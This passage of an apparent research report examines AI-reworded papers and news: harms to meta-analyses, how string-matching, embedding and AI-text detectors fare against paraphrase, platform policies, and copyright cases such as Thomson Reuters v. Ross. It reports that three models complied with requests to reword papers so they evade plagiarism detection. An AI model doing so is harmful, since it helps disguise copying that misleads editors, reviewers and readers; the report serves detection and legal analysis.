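A newspaper may lose readers when a website rewords one of its investigations, but a journal doesn't necessarily lose anything when somebody rewords one of its papers. Frontiers, which published 29% of the redundant papers that Maupin and colleagues found, charges authors and lets everyone read for free, so a redundant paper doesn't lose it any subscribers and normally brings in another fee.

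The main victims are people who rely on the research. Doctors and health officials often use meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate. Suppose four equally large studies find that a treatment helps 10, 20, 30 and 60 patients in every thousand, an average of 30. If the most favourable study appears three times under different names and nobody notices, the average rises to 40. Duplicates also make the result look more certain than it is. For example, if six different papers all describe the same people, treating them as independent studies makes the margin of error about 2.4 times too small (the square root of six).

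*How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* cites a landmark case in which hidden duplicates led a meta-analysis to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%. Careful reviewers can prevent such errors, though this takes time. For *National and Subnational Trends in Ischemic Heart Disease Burden in Iran, 1990–2023*, a review of heart disease research, the reviewers traced overlapping papers to their shared data and excluded those that added nothing. They could do this because the papers identified their data accurately. A copy with a changed study group and numbers, like the three that Maupin and colleagues made, would be much harder to match with its source.

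Repetition can also make a weak finding look well established. One NHANES study found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link anyway. Those three had 30 citations in total, while the more thorough study had two. A reader who judges by the number of papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion. This can happen without any copying. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked a factor to depression, and found that 15 of the links were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of factors tested.

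Copyright law offers little help with these problems. It doesn't protect facts or ideas, so a redundant paper that is worded differently may not infringe anyone's copyright. Even where a copyright owner could sue, the patient who received the wrong treatment and the unpaid reviewer who spent a weekend on a copied manuscript could not sue for infringement, because they don't own the work.

Reusing an idea without credit harms a particular researcher, whose career may depend on being known for it. But it can be hard to say who is at fault. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) summarises a commentary by Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who point out that researchers who don't do their own background reading may not realise that a tool has plagiarised. They want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can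 commit it by using AI, which would make the user responsible for checking.

Some of the harm falls on researchers who copied nobody. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers, two large publishers, no longer consider studies based only on NHANES unless researchers add further work. Spick and colleagues would go further by replacing unrestricted downloads of such data with controlled access and having researchers register each analysis in advance. A student without funding could lose access to one of the few large health datasets that are free to use.

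## Do the defences built against spinning still work?

Spinners usually left most of an article's words in place, and the defences against them relied on that. Software that looks for shared strings of words now misses most AI rewording. Newer tools compare meaning or look for signs of machine writing, and they work much better than they did a few years ago. But a similar meaning doesn't prove copying, and signs of machine writing don't show whose text the machine reworded.

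### Matching strings of words

Text-matching software cuts a document into short overlapping strings of words and looks for the same strings in other documents. Take this invented sentence:

> The hospital billed four hundred patients twice for the same blood test.

Its first three-word string is "the hospital billed", the next is "hospital billed four", and so on. Twelve words give ten strings.

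A spinner might turn the sentence into "The infirmary billed four hundred sufferers twice for the same blood test." A language model might write "Four hundred people each received two bills from the hospital for one blood test."

| String in the original | Also in the spun version? | Also in the paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| the hospital billed | no | no |
| hospital billed four | no | no |
| billed four hundred | yes | no |
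| four hundred patients | no | no |
| hundred patients twice | no | no |
| patients twice for | no | no |
| twice for the | yes | no |
| for the same | yes | no |
| the same blood | yes | no |
| same blood test | yes | no |
| **Share in common** | **50%** | **0%** |

The spinner changed only two of the twelve words but removed half the three-word strings, because changing a word breaks every string that contains it. The paraphrase still uses seven of the original's eleven different words, including "hospital", "blood" and "test", but it scores zero because it shares no three-word string with the original.

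A three-word string survives only if all three words do, so if each word has a probability *q* of staying in place, roughly *q*³ of the strings survive. When 84% of the words stay in place, about 59% of the strings survive, but when 35% stay, only about 4% do. A good paraphrase also moves many of the words it keeps, which lowers the score further. In a long document the score rarely reaches zero, because any two texts in English will share a few strings such as "one of the".

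Spinning had already weakened this defence. Zhang and colleagues compared four-word strings in spun articles and their source, and found similarity scores from 21% to 61%, depending on the spinner's settings. Unrelated articles scored 20%, so the most heavily spun copies looked almost like independent work.

Commercial checkers had similar trouble. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* reports a test of Turnitin and PlagScan on documents assembled from Wikipedia paragraphs.

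| Version of the text | Matched by Turnitin | Matched by PlagScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 65% |
| Spun by SpinnerChief, default setting | 75% | 19% |
| Spun by Spinbot | 30% | 0.5% |

Turnitin matched only 5% of the text from student theses even when the text was unaltered, apparently because its database held few of those theses.

For the 2025 plagiarism-detection competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran a string-matching program from 2012 on old and new test collections. It found 35% of the plagiarised text in the 2012 collection but only 8% in the new one, where language models had paraphrased the text. The text it flagged was also less likely to be plagiarised, at 59% in the new collection compared with 99% in the old one.

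### Recognising a spinner's work

Zhang and colleagues found a better way to catch spun articles. The Best Spinner could replace only words and phrases in its synonym dictionary, and they had a copy of that dictionary. Their program, DSpin, ignored every word the spinner could have changed and compared the rest, about 6% of an average article. Spun versions scored between 75% and 98% for similarity to their source, while unrelated articles scored 28%. In a further test with 600 spun articles made from 30 originals, DSpin matched every one to its source.

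This worked because the dictionary barely changed. 94% of it was the same after 138 days. A language model has no such list for investigators to obtain, and it may choose different words the next time it rewords the same text.

Wahle's group trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to recognise spun paragraphs without the source text for comparison. The training set was about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of them reworded by Spinbot. The group measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of spun paragraphs that a classifier finds with the share of flagged paragraphs that are actually spun. Two classifiers, BART and Longformer, scored above 99% on research papers, student theses and Wikipedia articles.

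The same classifiers scored much lower on text from SpinnerChief, which they hadn't seen in training. At SpinnerChief's default setting, Longformer scored between 63% and 76%, and a smaller model called DistilBERT scored between 37% and 45%, no better than guessing. The classifiers had apparently learned patterns specific to Spinbot rather than general signs of rewording, though this is an inference because the two companies don't reveal how their spinners work. In the 2022 test, the best detector's F1 score on GPT-3's paraphrases was 66%, according to Wahle.

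### Comparing meaning

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source, so software can look for paraphrases by comparing meanings instead of words. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores how close two lists are, with a maximum of 1. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), documents and their AI-reworded versions had an average similarity above 0.93.

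Two texts can also be close in meaning because they are about the same thing. The 2025 competition used pairs of papers on similar subjects, and the best method found 82% of the plagiarised text, but only 58% of what it flagged was plagiarised. The collection also included papers in which a model had reworded the paper's own paragraphs without taking anything from the other paper. Two of the methods that Greiner-Petter and colleagues tried for comparison flagged these paragraphs more often than the plagiarised ones, in one case twice as often. A newspaper that used such a tool would presumably get many false alarms when rivals covered the same press conference.

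The competitors in 2025 knew which two papers to compare, but an editor who receives a suspicious manuscript has to find the source first. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a competition on this harder task in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*. They had language models write 200 papers, each combining two to four published ones, and asked teams to find the sources among 100,000 papers.

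| Method | Sources found in the first 10 results | In the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 85% | 96% |
| Keyword search | 58% | 78% |
| Embeddings | 45% | 73% |

Ordinary keyword search beat embeddings because scientific papers contain many specialised terms that paraphrasing tends to leave unchanged. The best team combined the two methods and searched for each sentence separately, which helped find sources that had contributed only a little.

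Reducing 100,000 papers to ten helps an editor a lot, but the 85% is probably too optimistic for real manuscripts. Greiner-Petter and colleagues chose the 200 papers partly because they kept recognisable traces of their sources. Every paper was also plagiarised, so the test doesn't show how often the systems would cast suspicion on an honest author. The systems return ten papers even when there is nothing to find. Since no paper in the test had more than four sources, at least six of the ten results were wrong each time, and someone has to read them to tell which.

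A second collection had 543 papers without this selection. The best system tested on it found 80% of the sources in its first ten results, though the winning team's system wasn't tested. Some papers in this collection had little or no visible connection to the papers the model had received. Greiner-Petter and colleagues reasonably ask whether such a paper still contains enough of its sources to count as plagiarism, a question better software can't settle.

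Finding the source of a reworded news story is probably harder still, because news has fewer specialised terms than physics and many outlets cover the same events.

### Detecting AI text

An AI-text detector examines a document by itself, without comparing it to a source, and estimates whether a machine wrote it. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to produce likely ones. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

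Several tests give recent error rates for AI-text detectors. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors that anyone can download, including FastDetectGPT and Binoculars. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, tested a newer version of Pangram. In December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, reported that leading general-purpose models had become as good at detecting AI text as specialised detectors. They gave the model a text and asked who had written it.

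| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI text caught | Human text edited or reworded by AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Three commercial detectors | 0–4% | 99–100% | not tested |
| Perrone and Romano | FastDetectGPT and Binoculars | 1% (set in advance) | 91–94% | 15–31% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 0.3% | 97% | 52% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% | 79% |

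The last column is the relevant one for rewording, because a reworded article combines a person's ideas with a machine's sentences. All the detectors did worse on such text than on text a model wrote from scratch.

The figures in that column aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different texts and some of the edits were tiny. In the lightest version of one collection that Desai and colleagues used, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram is designed not to label light editing as AI writing, so some of its apparent misses are not mistakes. It flagged 55% of one set of human essays after a model had made minor corrections and 94% after a full rewrite. But in another collection, it flagged only 43% of the paraphrases. So a publisher can't assume that a detector that catches nearly all ordinary AI text will also catch reworded articles.

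The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. If an editor checks 10,000 human-written articles, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 of them, while a 0.01% rate would reduce that to about one. The choice of tool still matters, though. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth adds that even the commercial detectors in that study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

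Error rates also depend on how people read the results. GPTZero can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", with high, medium or low confidence. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate was very low for the "AI" label, but roughly ten times higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

Even a perfect AI detector would only show how somebody produced a text, not whom they took it from. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* reports that the detector Pangram classed 9.1% of 186,000 articles, published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, as partly or wholly AI-generated. We can't tell from this how many, if any, were rewritten from another newspaper's work. The 9.1% would include an article that a model wrote from a reporter's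 own notes, but not a rival's investigation that a reporter reworded by hand.

Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, that addresses part of this problem. It reduces a document to an outline of its points and judges whether a person or a model came up with them. When a model had only edited or reworded a human text, IdeaLens attributed the ideas to a human 95% of the time. Together with an ordinary detector, it could pick out documents with human ideas and machine wording. These would include both stolen articles and people's own drafts that a chatbot had polished.

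Desai and colleagues found that models can sometimes also name the original author of a reworded text. They had one model reword various texts to make the author's style harder to recognise, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 who had written them. For research papers, it named one of the authors 35% of the time before the rewording and 31% afterwards. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, it named the author for 32 before the rewording and an average of 27.5 afterwards. A model might therefore one day help an editor find the likely author of the text that was copied.

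The ability of a model to name who wrote a reworded text would help famous writers most. Opus 5.5 failed to name the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it, even before any rewording. A reporter on a small local paper would probably get little help. Even with a name, somebody would still have to find the original text and compare the two. The same ability also threatens people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as whistleblowers.

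### Google, Amazon and the AI companies

Companies that distribute text can act without proving that anyone copied it. Google's Panda update of 2011 made spinning less rewarding but did not end it. Its Penguin update of 2012 penalised sites that used manipulated links to raise their ranking.

A fluent rewrite on an established site can lack the clumsy prose and manipulated links of a typical spun page. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* describes several copied articles that appeared in Google News. One, on Worldtimetodays.com, reworded another site's article about Star Wars and addressed readers as "war of stars fans". The listed author had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. Google told 404 Media that it tried to keep spam out of Google News but didn't focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article.

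In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", meaning the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. The policy applies whether people or software write the pages. Google's examples include using generative AI to make pages that add no value, and the older method of copying other sites' material and altering it by swapping synonyms or translating it. The following month Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%.

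That is a large drop, but the figure is Google's own and covers every kind of poor page, so the effect on reworded articles could be larger or smaller. The policy hasn't kept them out of Google News, where investigators found National Today's copies two years later. The policy also targets bulk production, so a site that publishes a few reworded articles among its own reporting doesn't obviously break it. Each of those articles may still harm the original reporter as much as one from a content farm.

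Amazon's limit of three new self-published titles a day also targets volume. Amazon said when it announced the limit in September 2023 that very few publishers would be affected, so it probably stopped only the most extreme operations. It would not have affected someone selling a single reworded book. The same month, Amazon began requiring self-publishers to tell it when a book contained AI-generated text. It didn't show these declarations to shoppers, and the rule relied on people who copy books to be honest about how they made them.

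AI companies could in principle prevent their models from rewording other people's text, and OpenAI's terms of use already forbid customers to use its services in ways that infringe other people's rights. But a prompt usually doesn't show who owns the text in it. A journalist who wants a shorter version of her own article and a rival who wants to steal it can send the same request.

Models sometimes refuse, and some of the sites that NewsGuard caught in 2023 had published the refusals by mistake. But refusals seem to be a weak barrier. For the 2026 competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues asked four freely available models to merge published papers into new ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 898 produced usable text. Most of the others failed because of formatting errors, and the researchers mention no refusals. Their instructions didn't mention plagiarism, so there was little in them to trigger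 a refusal. But Maupin and colleagues openly asked for rewrites that would avoid plagiarism detection, and all three models they used complied.

Developers can also check what a model writes before the user sees it. OpenAI introduced a filter against copied text, but judging by the ChatGPT conversations from the news lawsuits, copying doesn't seem to have been more common before the filter than after. Copies may have been too rare for a filter to make a visible difference. Such a filter is text-matching software, so it can block a near-copy of a newspaper article but won't recognise the same article retold in new sentences.

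## When does a reworded text infringe copyright?

A rewrite thorough enough to get past a copying filter may not infringe copyright. American judges worked out how much rewording avoids infringement long before language models existed, in disputes over a stage comedy, an airship disaster, a novelist's letters and a president's memoirs. They are now applying the same principles to AI, mostly in early rulings that decide only whether a claim can go ahead.

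### Rewording cases before AI

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the playwright Anne Nichols claimed that a film had copied her comedy *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both, the children of a Jewish family and an Irish Catholic one marry in secret, and their fathers quarrel and later reconcile. Judge Learned Hand agreed that copyright must cover more than the exact text, since otherwise a plagiarist "would escape by immaterial variations". But he pointed out that anyone can describe a play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, until the description contains only ideas, which nobody owns. Hand thought no one would ever be able to fix the exact point where this happens. Nichols lost because the film shared only a general theme and a few stock characters with her play.

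A scene-by-scene retelling of a crime novel probably infringes copyright, even if it doesn't copy a single sentence. But any novelist can use the idea of a detective who discovers that her partner is the killer. A one-page plot summary falls somewhere in between, roughly where ChatGPT's disputed summaries of novels fall.

Works of history get less protection, because their authors didn't invent the events. A. A. Hoehling wrote a book arguing that a crew member had sabotaged the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in 1937. Another writer later published a book with the same theory, and Universal turned that book into a film. In *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios* (1980), the appeals court in New York held that the writer and Universal were free to use Hoehling's facts, research and even his explanation of the disaster. The court didn't protect his scenes in German beer halls either,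 because such scenes are standard in stories about that time and place. By the same reasoning, the columnist who borrowed a reporter's explanation of a hospital's overcharging would almost certainly not infringe.

In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987) a paraphrase did infringe. The biographer Ian Hamilton had quoted J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters at length, and when Salinger objected, he replaced many of the quotations with paraphrases. In one letter Salinger had imagined the elderly Charlie Chaplin naked at home, swinging one of his own organs around on a cane "like a dead rat". Hamilton's version kept the scene detail by detail but compared the organ to "a lifeless rodent", the kind of synonym swap found in spun articles. The court held that Hamilton had still taken Salinger's expression, and it blocked publication of the book in that form.

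Salinger's letters were unpublished, which counted heavily against Hamilton's fair use defence. Congress later amended the law so that being unpublished doesn't by itself rule out fair use. The letters were also full of imagery Salinger had invented, and a plain news report has far less of it.

The Supreme Court considered an article that mixed quotation and paraphrase in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). The political magazine *The Nation* had obtained Gerald Ford's memoirs before publication and printed an article of about 2,250 words based on them. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for the first excerpts, then cancelled the deal and withheld $12,500. The Court rejected *The Nation*'s fair use defence, but based its decision on the 300 to 400 words that the magazine had quoted exactly. It didn't hold that the facts and paraphrases in the rest of the article infringed.

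Changing the words isn't enough to avoid infringement if the author's expression survives, but anyone can take the facts and ideas alone. A language model can probably rewrite an ordinary news article thoroughly enough to avoid infringing, since rewrites like those Metales and colleagues tested keep a story's facts but little of its wording. An equally thorough rewording of a travel essay could still infringe if the author's comparisons and jokes survived, as the dead rat did.

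### Summaries of novels

The events in a novel are the author's invention, so even an accurate summary of them may copy protected expression. George R. R. Martin, David Baldacci and other authors made this argument against OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had summarised their books and outlined sequels. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claim because the authors hadn't attached the outputs to their complaint, and because a summary or outline by its nature can't be substantially similar to a full-length novel. On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the claim.

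Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that Stein relied on two ChatGPT outputs about Martin's books. One summarized *A Game of Thrones* in about 580 words, and the other outlined an alternative sequel to a later book in the series. Stein used the "more discerning observer" test, which sets aside the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect and compares the rest. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he added in a footnote that the simpler "ordinary observer" test would have led to the same result.

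Stein wrote that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". Stein drew on two earlier cases in which courts had found detailed summaries substantially similar to the originals. One case was about a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, and the other was about children's versions of famous novels. Stein admitted that ChatGPT's summaries were less detailed than those in the earlier cases.

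The ChatGPT summary was much less detailed than the *Twin Peaks* guide, which ran to 128 pages. It is 580 words long, about 0.2% of the length of Martin's 694-page novel, and it is hard to see how a plain summary that short can convey the novel's tone. The authors have a better argument about the selection and arrangement of events, which Stein also mentioned. Martin decided who dies, who betrays whom and in what order, and a short summary can keep many of those decisions.

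### Would a book report infringe?

Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* argues that Stein's ruling would effectively outlaw many book reports. It quotes the law professor Matthew Sag, who compared ChatGPT's summary with Wikipedia's plot summary of the same novel. Wikipedia's is longer, at about 800 words, and covers the same main story lines. Sag argues that if ChatGPT's summary infringes, thousands of Wikipedia entries are at risk too.

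The description of such summaries as "very likely infringing" is Sag's, though Techdirt attributes it to the judge. Stein held only that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He was ruling on a request to dismiss the claim at the start of the case, when a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claim is plausible. A jury could still find the opposite, and Stein didn't decide whether the summaries were fair use. A pupil's book report would have a very good fair use defence, since it is educational, earns no money and doesn't replace the novel.

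This answers the claim about book reports but not all of Sag's concern. A judge who thinks a summary is clearly too different from its source can end the case at this stage, and Stein had done so with news summaries six months earlier. After the October ruling, somebody sued over a short plot summary may have to rely on fair use, and Techdirt estimates that a ruling on fair use costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Nobody is likely to sue a schoolchild, but the owner of a small website with thousands of plot summaries has more reason to worry.

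### Summaries of news

In the earlier case, the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, had submitted about a dozen pages of news summaries from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, reports that Stein dismissed the claim in April 2025 because the summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". They also arranged the facts differently, in bullet points or short paragraphs. The dismissal is a little surprising because two of the outputs contained long verbatim extracts.

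Stein followed *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a case about a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The appeals court found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they followed the articles closely from sentence to sentence. But it cleared abstracts that rearranged the facts and phrased them differently.

In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court as Stein, allowed a claim about news summaries to go ahead. Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, *The Guardian* and other publishers had sued Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. According to Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025), they submitted 75 examples of what Cohere's model Command had produced from their articles. Some reproduced the articles, and others were "substitutive summaries", the publishers' term for summaries that could replace the originals. Cohere had asked McMahon to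 dismiss the claim over the summaries, arguing that the model had taken only facts and put them into "new and original sentences".

McMahon found it plausible that the summaries had copied more than facts. As Diab points out, many of the outputs were nearly identical to the articles, and one copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. Much of the evidence in the Cohere case was therefore closer to light editing than to paraphrase. This probably explains the different results better than any disagreement between the two judges about the law.

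McMahon also declined to set a percentage of copied text above which a summary infringes, according to Ervin Cohen & Jessup, because even a small amount may capture the most important part of an article. A model that shortens a long profile to three paragraphs could therefore infringe if those paragraphs closely follow the profile's most important passage. The publisher would still have to show that the passage contains protected expression, not just the most newsworthy facts.

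Most answers in Bridgman and Owen's audit of Canadian news were partial summaries, which probably resemble the outputs in the April case more than the worst examples in the Cohere case. If judges follow these two rulings, most such summaries may be lawful even if they don't credit the newspaper.

In two earlier California cases, *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023) and *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors argued that everything a model writes is an adaptation of the books it was trained on. The judges dismissed those claims because the authors hadn't identified outputs that were similar enough to their books. Publishers now usually submit examples of such outputs. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that Stein again allowed claims over AI outputs to proceed in December 2025.

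According to Diab, no court had decided as of February 2026 whether an AI summary that resembles its source could still be fair use. Diab thinks many such summaries should qualify, because an AI assistant does more than shorten articles. It can also compare several sources, answer further questions and explain a story to a ten-year-old. This defence is stronger for an answer drawn from five newspapers than for one that retells a single investigation. The Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to qualify as a new kind of use when its purpose is to summarise or abridge the articles it finds.

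An AI assistant normally has to copy an article to summarise it, and that copy may also infringe, even if nothing protected appears in the summary. Courts have often accepted such intermediate copying as fair use, as they did when Google scanned library books to build a search tool, but the court in Thomson Reuters v. Ross rejected the fair use defence.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from opinions. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but Ross also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train its system. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

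Ross then bought training material from LegalEase Solutions. Lawyers working for LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, marked "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), the trial judge's opinion, describes a guide that showed the lawyers how to turn headnotes into questions and told them not to simply copy and paste. The lawyers were rewording by hand, so the case concerns paraphrase as well as AI training.

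The court keeps the real headnotes and questions sealed, so Judge Stephanos Bibas made up an example for the opinion. This one is also invented, and works in the same way:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Judge's opinion | We see no reason why an owner who has heard that a step has given way, and leaves it as it is, should not answer for the injuries of a lodger who trips there. |
| Westlaw headnote | A landlord who knows of a broken stair and fails to repair it is liable for a tenant's fall. |
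| Question in the memo | Is a landlord who knows of a broken stair and fails to repair it liable for a tenant's fall? |

The lawyer turned the headnote into a question by moving one word. A question written directly from the opinion would probably have mentioned an owner, a step and a lodger.

Bibas used the same reasoning to decide what LegalEase had copied. Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. Bibas compared 2,830 of them, one by one, with the matching questions and opinions, and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243, or 79% of those he compared. He left the rest for trial, where a jury would also have to decide whether the copyright in some of the 2,243 had expired.

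The ruling covers only the clearest cases. Bibas explained that the less protected expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe it. Each of the 2,243 questions followed the language of its headnote very closely and the language of the opinion much less closely. If a lawyer had rewritten the headnote more freely, for example as "Must landlords compensate tenants injured on stairs they neglected to fix?", a jury would have had a harder decision.

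On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters on the two main questions in the appeal, finding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use wasn't fair (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). Ross didn't dispute that LegalEase had copied the headnotes or that Ross was responsible for the copying, so the decision adds little about how far a paraphrase must differ from its source.

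#### Were the headnotes original?

A work needs only a little creativity to qualify for copyright. In 2023 Bibas thought a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion, and he left the question to a jury. In 2025 he concluded that even a headnote that quotes an opinion exactly can be original, comparing the editor to a sculptor who chooses which parts of a marble block to cut away. According to Law360, Ross replied that an editor can't turn a sentence nobody owns into someone's property by lifting it out of an opinion.

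The Third Circuit gave a more practical reason. Editors had to choose which legal issue to cover and which facts and reasoning to include, so that each headnote made sense by itself. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that these choices showed the "creative spark" that copyright requires.

The main objection to this part of the ruling concerns merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways. Otherwise, whoever owned those wordings would in effect own the idea. Bibas rejected the defence in a few lines, reasoning that a point of law can be expressed in many ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the appeals court "gets merger wrong". The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief*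 (2025) had also argued that merger rules out copyright in individual headnotes.

The objection has some merit. Westlaw's guidelines tell its editors to be brief and accurate and generally to follow the court's language, which limits their choice of wording. There are probably few good ways to state the rule about the broken stair in one sentence. Before the appeals court ruled, Anna Chauvet of the law firm Finnegan suggested as a compromise that headnotes might get only "thin" protection, so that another text could resemble them closely without infringing.

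Bibas's method provides a partial answer. The 2,243 headnotes all differed clearly from the opinions, so each point could be worded in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. LegalEase's lawyers could have written a third version from the opinion. But two or three possible wordings are still few, and merger can apply even when more than one wording is possible.

A court in New York also applied the merger doctrine to a published list of diamond prices, reasoning that a price can be stated only as a number. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rapaport v. Nivoda*. Merger matters for AI rewording because models often restate short factual sentences, such as a definition or a medical finding. If courts apply merger narrowly, a paraphrase of such a sentence could infringe even though there was hardly any other way to say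 it.

#### Was the copying fair use?

Ross's search engine returned passages from judicial opinions and never showed users a headnote. Judge Bibas still rejected the fair use defence, although he found that two of the four factors favoured Ross.

| Factor | Bibas's reasoning | In favour of |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Ross copied for profit, to build a tool with much the same purpose as Westlaw | Thomson Reuters |
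| Nature of the work | Headnotes take some creativity, but less than a novel | Ross |
| Amount used | The public never received the headnotes from Ross | Ross |
| Effect on the market | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could harm a potential market for AI training data | Thomson Reuters |

Bibas gave the first and fourth factors the most weight. Ross had pointed out that it used only about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or less than 0.1%. Bibas answered that *The Nation* had lost its case over about 300 words copied from Ford's memoirs, so a small share doesn't by itself make copying fair.

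Ross's best argument was that the copying was only an intermediate step. In earlier cases, courts had let software companies copy a rival's code to make compatible products. Bibas replied that those companies had to copy the code to reach the unprotected functions inside it. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have paid LegalEase to write questions without using them.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds it puzzling that Judge Bibas saw no new purpose in Ross's use even though he accepted that Ross's output contained no headnotes. The Third Circuit conceded slightly more than Bibas, accepting that training an AI system was arguably a somewhat different use, but it called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was training the system to compete with Westlaw.

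This was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It doesn't bind the New York courts hearing the cases against OpenAI and Cohere, and Bibas stressed that Ross's system didn't generate text. A chatbot has many uses unrelated to the books it was trained on, so its developer may have a better argument than Ross had about the purpose of its copying. But a company whose chatbot shows users a close paraphrase of an article can't argue, as Ross could, that the public never received the copied material.

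Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continues. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

### Two European cases

European courts also ask whether a copier took the author's creative choices, but the European Union has no general fair use defence, so a copier needs permission or one of a list of specific exceptions. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish media-monitoring service, the EU Court of Justice held that 11 words from a newspaper article could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In a December 2025 ruling about furniture designs, the same court said that an infringing copy must reproduce the original's creative elements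 recognisably.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in a Munich court over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced with some changes in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they get the chatbot to write. On November 11, 2025, the court rejected both arguments. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that memorising them was itself copying, and that the outputs infringed because the original elements of the lyrics were still recognisable in them.

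OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which permits copying to analyse large collections of text. The court accepted that the exception can cover preparing training data, but not a model that stores whole lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

Copied expression is easy to recognise in song lyrics, since they are short and much of their value lies in the exact words. The Munich court didn't have to decide whether a chatbot infringes copyright when it retells a news story in new sentences.

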